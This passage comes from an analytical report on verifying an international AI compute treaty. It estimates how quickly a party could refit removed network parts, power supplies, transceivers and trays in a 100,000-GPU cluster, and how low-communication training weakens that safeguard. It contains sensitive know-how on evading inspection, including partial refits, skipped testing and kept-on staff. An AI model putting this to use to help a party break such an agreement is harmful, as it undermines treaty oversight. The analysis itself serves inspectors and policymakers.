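That is about half the draft treaty's limit and a thousandth of 5 × 10^26. Twenty groups of eight GPUs have only about as many GPUs as two GB300 racks, and one isolated rack could do the same amount of computation in about seven weeks.

A party with a partly dismantled cluster would have much more powerful groups than the 20 that Lidin and colleagues linked. If it linked 20 racks in the same way and lost little speed, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days and 10^25 in less than two months. Nobody appears to have published a run with groups that large and links that slow, but there is no obvious technical barrier to one.

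Linking all 1,400 racks of a large cluster would be much harder. Douillard and colleagues tested up to 16 groups and found slightly worse results at 16, which they expect larger models and more data to offset. Beyond a certain amount, adding data to each training step helps very little, so having more groups means less data for each one. Epoch AI reports a maximum of 63 million tokens per step for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based. Split among 1,400 racks, that would be 45,000 tokens each, probably too few to keep each rack's 72 GPUs busy.

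### Data centres with fast links

Epoch AI studied whether a company could train one model across widely separated sites if it built fast links between them. In its example, a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Together, the data centres use 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training. Each step takes about five seconds, and the exchange has to fit into a quarter of a second to add no more than 5 per cent to the total time. Distance adds little delay, because light travels the length of the fibre in only 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is harder to provide, because each link has to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that the network would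 cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings.

Racks moved into separate buildings, or even separate states, could therefore still train together. But the plan does little to weaken the case for removing network parts, because it needs so many of them. Each site would have about 240 switches with the same capacity as the reference block's SN5600s, along with the optics to drive the fibres. An inspectorate that held a cluster's switches and transceivers could also look for orders that large.

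Low-communication training is the more serious challenge because it needs none of this equipment. It most weakens the case for removing network parts when runs are between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A party could finish a run of that size in days or weeks by linking about 20 racks over connections no faster than home broadband. Removing network parts still looks effective against a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because a party would have to link about 147 racks to finish within a year. That is more than seven times the number of groups that trained Covenant-72B at the same time.

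## How long would it take to put each part back in a large cluster?

Two hundred technicians could probably refit the power supplies of a 100,000-GPU cluster and restart it in three to five days. Refitting its cable cartridges would take them four to seven weeks, and most other parts would take between these two times. These are estimates, because nobody appears to have published a record of taking a large training cluster apart and restoring it. The closest evidence is how long new clusters took to build.

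The estimates come from a simple formula:

reinstall time = transport + (units × minutes per unit) ÷ (workers × working minutes per day) + testing and repair

Transport usually adds the least time. If the parts are in the same country and their custodian releases them, lorries can deliver the first of them within a day. All the cluster's transceivers fit in two containers. The NVLink switch trays need more than 150 containers when packed in Lenovo's cartons, but technicians can start installing the first load while the rest is in transit.

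### Two minutes per transceiver

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has at least 400,000 transceivers in its compute network. Suppose refitting each one takes two minutes, and 200 technicians work ten hours a day:

400,000 modules × 2 minutes = 800,000 minutes of work

200 technicians × 600 minutes = 120,000 minutes of work per day

800,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 6.7 days

Two minutes per module allows about a minute to fit it and 30 seconds to find, clean and plug in each of its two fibres. That is fast, but probably possible for someone who does nothing else all day. At four minutes per module, the job takes 13 days. A full third layer of switches would raise the number of modules to 600,000 and increase both estimates by half. If the agreement required storing only the 100,000 modules in the GPUs' adapters, the same crew could refit them in two to three days.

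Few sourced times are available, so most have to be assumed. Manufacturers mostly publish times for steps whose length depends on a fluid or a program, such as Lenovo's 10 to 20 minutes for filling a manifold, or NVIDIA's 20-minute stress test after refitting a DGX B300 motherboard tray. No manual seems to give a time for plugging in a transceiver or sliding in a tray. Google's engineers reported that rewiring optical circuit switches took several hours of labour per rack, but they didn't report how many fibres they moved.

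Inspectors could fill this gap themselves by timing the crew as it removes the parts and then refits one rack. A full rehearsal on the reference block would take little labor, since ten technicians could refit its 2,304 modules in a day at two minutes per module. However, the drill would also train the people who might later carry out a violation.

The number of technicians is even more uncertain than the time per module. The work needs care but little training, and a government in a hurry could bring in soldiers or staff from other data centres. Three shifts around the clock would refit all 400,000 modules in under three days. About 1,400 technicians, one for each rack, would finish in roughly ten hours if they did not get in one another's way.

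### The same sum for other parts

**Power supplies.** The cluster has about 67,000 of them. They click in by hand, so one minute each seems fair:

67,000 × 1 minute ÷ 120,000 ≈ 0.6 days

The rack layout in NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* has four power shelves near the floor and four near the top, the highest almost 1.9 metres up. Technicians would need stepladders to reach half of the power supplies, which might double the refitting time to about a day.

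**Scale-out switches.** Mounting one of the 11,000 boxes might take two people 15 minutes, or 30 minutes of work. In the reference block, six fibre ends per GPU plug into switches, so the larger cluster has at least 600,000. If the transceivers stayed in the switches during storage, the sum is:

(11,000 × 30 minutes + 600,000 × 0.5 minutes) ÷ 120,000 ≈ 5.3 days

About half of that time goes on fibres. Better rails or more lifting equipment would therefore not speed up the job very much.

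**NVLink switch trays.** If a crew of two needs half an hour to fill each tray with coolant and slide it in, that is an hour of work per tray:

12,500 × 60 minutes ÷ 120,000 ≈ 6.3 days

The switch trays are easy to reach, in the middle of the rack and about 80 to 120 centimetres above its base. Equipment could be the bigger problem, because each crew needs a lift and a coolant pump. A hundred crews working at once would need a hundred of each. With only 20 of each, the job would take a month, however many workers were available. An agreement could put the lifts in storage too, although a party could buy or borrow more.

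**Compute trays** need nearly the same procedure, plus reconnecting the network cables at the front. The 25,000 trays would take 12.5 days at an hour of work each.

**Cable cartridges.** The rack has to be empty before technicians can refit them, so this sum includes all 37,500 trays. Suppose the four cartridges in each rack and their bracket take two people two hours:

(1,389 racks × 4 hours + 37,500 trays × 1 hour) ÷ 2,000 hours of work per day ≈ 21.5 days

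If the owner had put the compute trays back in the meantime, crews would first have to remove 25,000 of them. At an hour each, that would add 12.5 days.

**Cooling units.** With one coolant distribution unit per rack, the cluster has about 1,400. If two people can position one and connect its pipes and power in four hours, 200 technicians would finish in just under six days. Refitting only the 2,800 pumps, at half an hour each, would take less than a day. Removing air from the coolant takes longer and is harder to predict. David Quirk estimated days or even weeks for a large new system, but a small loop serving one rack should be much quicker.

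### Which steps have to wait

With enough crews, most of this work can be done on many racks at once, because the racks do not depend on one another until the network tests.

Within a rack, the installation order is mostly fixed. The manifolds, busbar and cable cartridges go in first because the trays cover them. The trays go in next, and coolant must be flowing before the chips run. On the scale-out network, the switches go in before the transceivers, and the transceivers before the fibres. A technician can plug in a fibre while both ends are off, but testing it requires power, cooling and a working device at each end.

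Storing a second kind of part does not always double the delay. One crew can push in power supplies while another cleans fibres, and with enough people the two jobs together take only as long as the slower one. Reinstalling NVLink switch trays and the transceivers in the adapters at the same time would be harder, because both crews would need the same space in front of the racks.

Software adds little delay if the operator prepares it. NVIDIA's rack management program keeps an entry for every compute tray, NVLink switch tray and power shelf, which comes to 35 entries per rack and nearly 49,000 for the cluster. For a new rack, the operator sets up one compute tray, copies its entry 18 times and corrects the network addresses. If each tray returns to its old slot, the old entries should still be right. If the trays come back in a different order, the operator has to match the entries to the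 trays again, which a script could do from the addresses.

### Testing and repair

A cluster can have every part in place and still be unable to train. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by the AI company Imbue, is the most detailed public account of this stage. It describes setting up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers, connected by 320 InfiniBand switches in three tiers.

About 10 per cent of the servers failed to start. The causes included loose or miswired cables, broken power supplies and bad drives. In about a quarter of the servers, staff had to unplug and reconnect internal cables, presumably because people had jostled them while working on the GPUs nearby. The plan for the top tier of the network was also wrong and produced eight separate networks instead of one. After rewiring, almost every switch port overheated because gaps between the switches let hot air flow back to the front.

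More faults appeared when data started moving. Many ports made errors or kept dropping out and coming back. Technicians cleaned and reseated them, and Imbue disabled the ones that still did not work. InfiniBand can usually route traffic around a bad link, but this became unreliable when about 10 per cent of the network had problems.

Imbue then ran a burn-in, running equipment at full load to expose weak parts. It pushed as much data as possible through every port and kept the ports that still worked at the end of the day. It also had a 15-minute bandwidth test for links that fail intermittently and a test across many servers that could take 12 to 24 hours to reveal a fault.

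These tests run on all the machines at once, so they take about as long for 100,000 GPUs as for 4,000, but repair work grows with the cluster. If 10 per cent of the larger cluster's 400,000 fibre links needed repair, at 15 minutes each, 200 technicians would need five days. If only 1 per cent did, they would need half a day. Imbue's figure of 10 per cent is probably too high for a refit, because it comes from a new network with design mistakes.

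Testing and repair would take roughly three to eight days, allowing one day to start the machines and check the wiring, one for the burn-in and one for the long diagnostic test. This assumes an experienced operator that already has its tests. Imbue wrote many of its tests as it went, and its entire project, including training the model, took "a few months". Much of the preparation is now available ready-made. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* (2025) provides a checklist and automation tools, and the program introduced in NVIDIA's *About This Document* can install new firmware across a cluster, including on its transceivers.

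The Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory is closer in size to the clusters considered here. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (Ibeid, Sakarda and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, in which 5,600 switches and 200,000 links connect more than 60,000 GPUs. Engineers first checked that the switches and links in each group, normally one cabinet, were healthy, and then ran tests across the whole machine. In one test, every server sent data to every other. Another created congestion to measure how much it slowed ordinary traffic.

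Aurora, one of the fastest computers in the world, set its records with about a tenth of its servers left out. The tests before those runs covered 9,658 of its 10,624 servers, and a later test reached 96.5 per cent. A party in a hurry to reassemble a cluster could also start without the faulty servers and repair them later.

### How fast was Colossus?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. NVIDIA (2024) gives two durations: 122 days to build the facility and the computer, and 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. People often combine these into a claim about the whole machine, as in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk set up 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 19 days*. But NVIDIA does not give the number of GPUs that were running on day 19, and it was probably about a third of the total.

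Musk announced on 22 July 2024 that training had started, and described a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, as Tom's Hardware (2024) reported. SemiAnalysis estimated that only about 32,000 were there, with the rest due in the last quarter of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics. The site's electricity supply supports the lower number. It had 8 megawatts from the grid, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis spotted what looked like 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each in satellite images, Tom's Hardware reported:

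8 + 14 × 2.5 = 43 megawatts

43 megawatts ÷ 32,000 GPUs ≈ 1.3 kilowatts each

xAI's planned 150 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs works out at 1.5 kilowatts each, so 43 megawatts would have been slightly tight even for 32,000. Both estimates come from the same firm, but the limit on power applies whoever calculates it.

If NVIDIA's 19 days ended on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July. The rest of the timeline is then:

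| Date in 2024 | Time since first rack | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 19 days | About 32,000 running | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| 2 September | 61 days | 100,000 "online" | Musk, in Fortune (2024) |
| Late September | About 12 weeks | 100,000 running at the same time | Unnamed sources, in Semafor |

At 32,000 GPUs every 19 days, installing 100,000 would take 59 days, so Musk's date is plausible for installation. Getting everything to run at once apparently took a few more weeks. At least some of the delay was due to power rather than labour. In January 2025, xAI was still using temporary generators while the local utility arranged a new substation for the first 150 megawatts, according to Fortune (2025).

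Colossus is a rough test of the formula. At the assumed pace, 200 technicians could fit the transceivers and fibres for 32,000 GPUs in about two days, far less than 19 days. Connecting the network may have been a small part of the work, or two minutes per module may be too optimistic. NVIDIA does not give the size of the workforce, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that each rack in xAI's cluster held 64 GPUs and its own coolant distribution unit. That means xAI installed about 500 racks in 19 days, or 26 a day, and did enough plumbing, wiring and testing to begin training. Lockwood also mentions rumours that the cluster's four halls were not designed to run as one system. If the rumours are right, xAI had less network to test than it would have had with a single cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

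A refit should be faster than this because the building, racks and power are already there. Twelve weeks is therefore a cautious upper estimate for a capable operator with a similar workforce.

### Slower records

Other clusters took longer, mostly for reasons unrelated to fitting parts. At Aurora, the first pieces arrived in November 2021, and Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Blade Installation Complete* (2023) dates the end of the installation to 22 June 2023. The main units were 10,624 blades, each holding six GPUs and two host processors. That is about 18 blades a day. At that rate, the 25,000 compute trays in a 100,000-GPU cluster would take almost four years to install.

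The rate is so low because parts came late. Technicians installed blades as the factory delivered them, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne installs final components of Aurora supercomputer*, and The Next Platform (2023) blames delays with Intel's new processors. Aurora still shows that crews can install more than 10,000 heavy, liquid-cooled units, though they need suitable lifting equipment. Each blade weighed around 70 pounds (32 kilograms), slightly more than a GB300 compute tray, and the team used a special machine to lower the blades into place.

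Aurora first scored above one exaflop (10^18 calculations per second) in the world rankings in June 2024, a year after its last blade went in. It was the first large machine to use Intel's new GPU and had the largest network of its type, so its engineers were also finding faults in the designs. An owner refitting a cluster that had already trained models would not have to repeat that work.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, started building one of the first H100 training clusters in January 2023 and used it to set a benchmark record in June. xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, took six months to reach 200 megawatts, about the power of 100,000 GB300 GPUs. Other companies took around 15 months to build large clusters, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 946 megawatts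 of computing equipment by August 2026. None of these timelines separates fitting racks from constructing buildings and power supplies, so they are poor guides to how long a refit would take.

### Faults that would come back, and faults that would not

A refit would avoid some of the problems Imbue had in its first build. The flawed wiring plan and most of the wrong drivers and settings would not recur, because the owner would be restoring a network that had already worked. The owner would also have labels and port maps, and the staff could practise on a few racks beforehand.

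Dirty fibres would be a problem again, since technicians would be handling every plug. Hot air could be too, because a half-refitted network rack has similar gaps between switches. Covering the gaps with panels normally prevents this, provided technicians have brought them. Jostled internal cables are a concern for any agreement that involves opening servers, but less so for GB300 trays that stay closed.

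Storage and transport would add some faults. Seals can dry out, capacitors can deteriorate, and a few parts will be damaged in transit. The machines that stayed behind may also fail when they restart after a year or more without power. Imbue's rule of thumb for the newest hardware is that about 3 per cent of machines break each week, with the same few machines accounting for most of the failures. If the same rate applied to compute trays, the large cluster would have 750 failures a week. A cluster that has already run for a year should do better, because its owner will have fixed or replaced many of the bad machines.

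Operators would bring up a few rows of racks at a time. Imbue found that restarting many servers together could overload the InfiniBand network's management program, which then had to restart as well. Working in stages also lets operators find leaks and faulty links before the whole cluster is running.

Parts are easier to keep than the technicians who know the cluster. If an agreement lasted five years, many of those technicians would leave, and their replacements would have to learn from old documents on old equipment. The time needed to refit the cluster might then be closer to that of a first build. An owner planning a violation could avoid this delay by keeping a team in training at another data centre.

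### Five-minute trays

NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin compute trays are much quicker to assemble than earlier ones. An NVIDIA executive told Fast Company Middle East that assembly takes five minutes instead of two to three hours, with a 95 per cent chance of getting it right the first time. DataCenterNews reports a different NVIDIA figure, a drop from hours to one minute. Tom's Hardware reporters who toured an NVIDIA laboratory described a tray sliding together in minutes. NVIDIA attributes the faster assembly mainly to a circuit board down the middle of the tray, which replaces the internal cables.

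The one-minute and five-minute figures may cover different steps, and neither appears to come from an independent measurement. Both are for building a tray from its components. They exclude installing the finished tray in a rack, where the lift, the coolant and the rear connectors determine how long the work takes. The estimate of half an hour per tray for a crew of two therefore stays the same.

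Faster assembly would matter if an agreement required technicians to take the trays apart, for example to remove their network adapters. Suppose putting each tray back together takes as long as assembling a new one:

25,000 trays × 2.5 hours ÷ 2,000 hours of work per day ≈ 31 days

25,000 trays × 5 minutes ÷ 120,000 minutes of work per day ≈ 1 day

Refitting only the adapters would take less time than a complete assembly on either system, but the ratio between the two systems' times matters more. Storing parts from inside the tray could delay a GB300 cluster by weeks, while on Vera Rubin it might add only a day or two to the time needed to move the trays.

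### Restarting only part of the cluster

The sums so far assume that the party refits everything before it starts training. It would often do better to refit some of the racks and start there. Take the transceivers, with one day for transport, two minutes per module and three days of testing. Using the earlier estimates of training speed, the number of days from the decision to refit until the end of the run is:

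| GPUs refitted | Refitting | 10^24 FLOP run | 10^25 FLOP run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 days | 5 days | 12 days | 390 days |
| 33,000 | 2.2 days | 6 days | 9 days | 123 days |
| 100,000 | 6.7 days | 11 days | 11 days | 49 days |

For a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, refitting a tenth of the cluster is enough and halves the total time. For a run ten times larger, refitting a third is close to the best choice. Waiting for all 100,000 GPUs is worthwhile only for the largest run, and even then the party could start training on the first racks and expand onto the others from a saved copy of the model. Imbue similarly trained on 100 to 200 of its 511 servers during its repairs.

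Testing takes up more than half of the five days in the first row. A reckless party could skip most of it and accept more frequent crashes. At 10,000 GPUs, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 18 hours, so a few crashes would not matter much.

### Estimates for each part

The first hands-on figure in the table below uses the minutes per unit given above, and the second doubles them. The totals add one day of transport. In practice, fitting and testing would overlap, shortening the longer jobs by some days. With 1,000 technicians and enough lifts and space, hands-on time would fall to a fifth, but testing would take nearly as long.

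| Part | Units for 100,000 GPUs | Hands-on time, 200 technicians | What must come first | Testing and repair | Estimated total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supplies | 67,000 | 0.5–1 day | Power shelves in place, coolant flowing before start-up | 1–3 days | 3–5 days | Medium: simple, repetitive work |
| Coolant pumps | 2,800 | About 1 day | Coolant units and pipes in place | 1–3 days | 3–5 days | Medium: depends on air in the loop |
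| Transceivers, adapters only | 100,000 | 2–3 days | Compute trays in racks | 3–6 days | 6–10 days | Medium: fault rate uncertain |
| Transceivers, all | 400,000 | 7–13 days | Switches and compute trays in racks | 3–8 days | 11–22 days | Medium: number of workers matters most |
| Scale-out switches | 11,000 | 5–11 days | Rails, power and port map | 3–8 days | 9–20 days | Medium to low: few records of fibre work |
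| NVLink switch trays | 12,500 | 6–13 days | Cartridges, busbar and manifolds | 2–5 days | 9–19 days | Low: lifts and coolant pumps may run short |
| Coolant distribution units | 1,400 | 6–11 days | Building water, pipes and power | 3–21 days, including removal of air | 10–33 days | Low: design of the loop varies |
| Compute trays | 25,000 | 13–25 days | Cartridges, busbar and manifolds | 3–8 days | 17–34 days | Low: same shortages, more trays |
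| Cable cartridges | 5,600 | 22–43 days, including all trays | Empty racks | 3–8 days | 26–52 days | Low: no record of doing this at scale |
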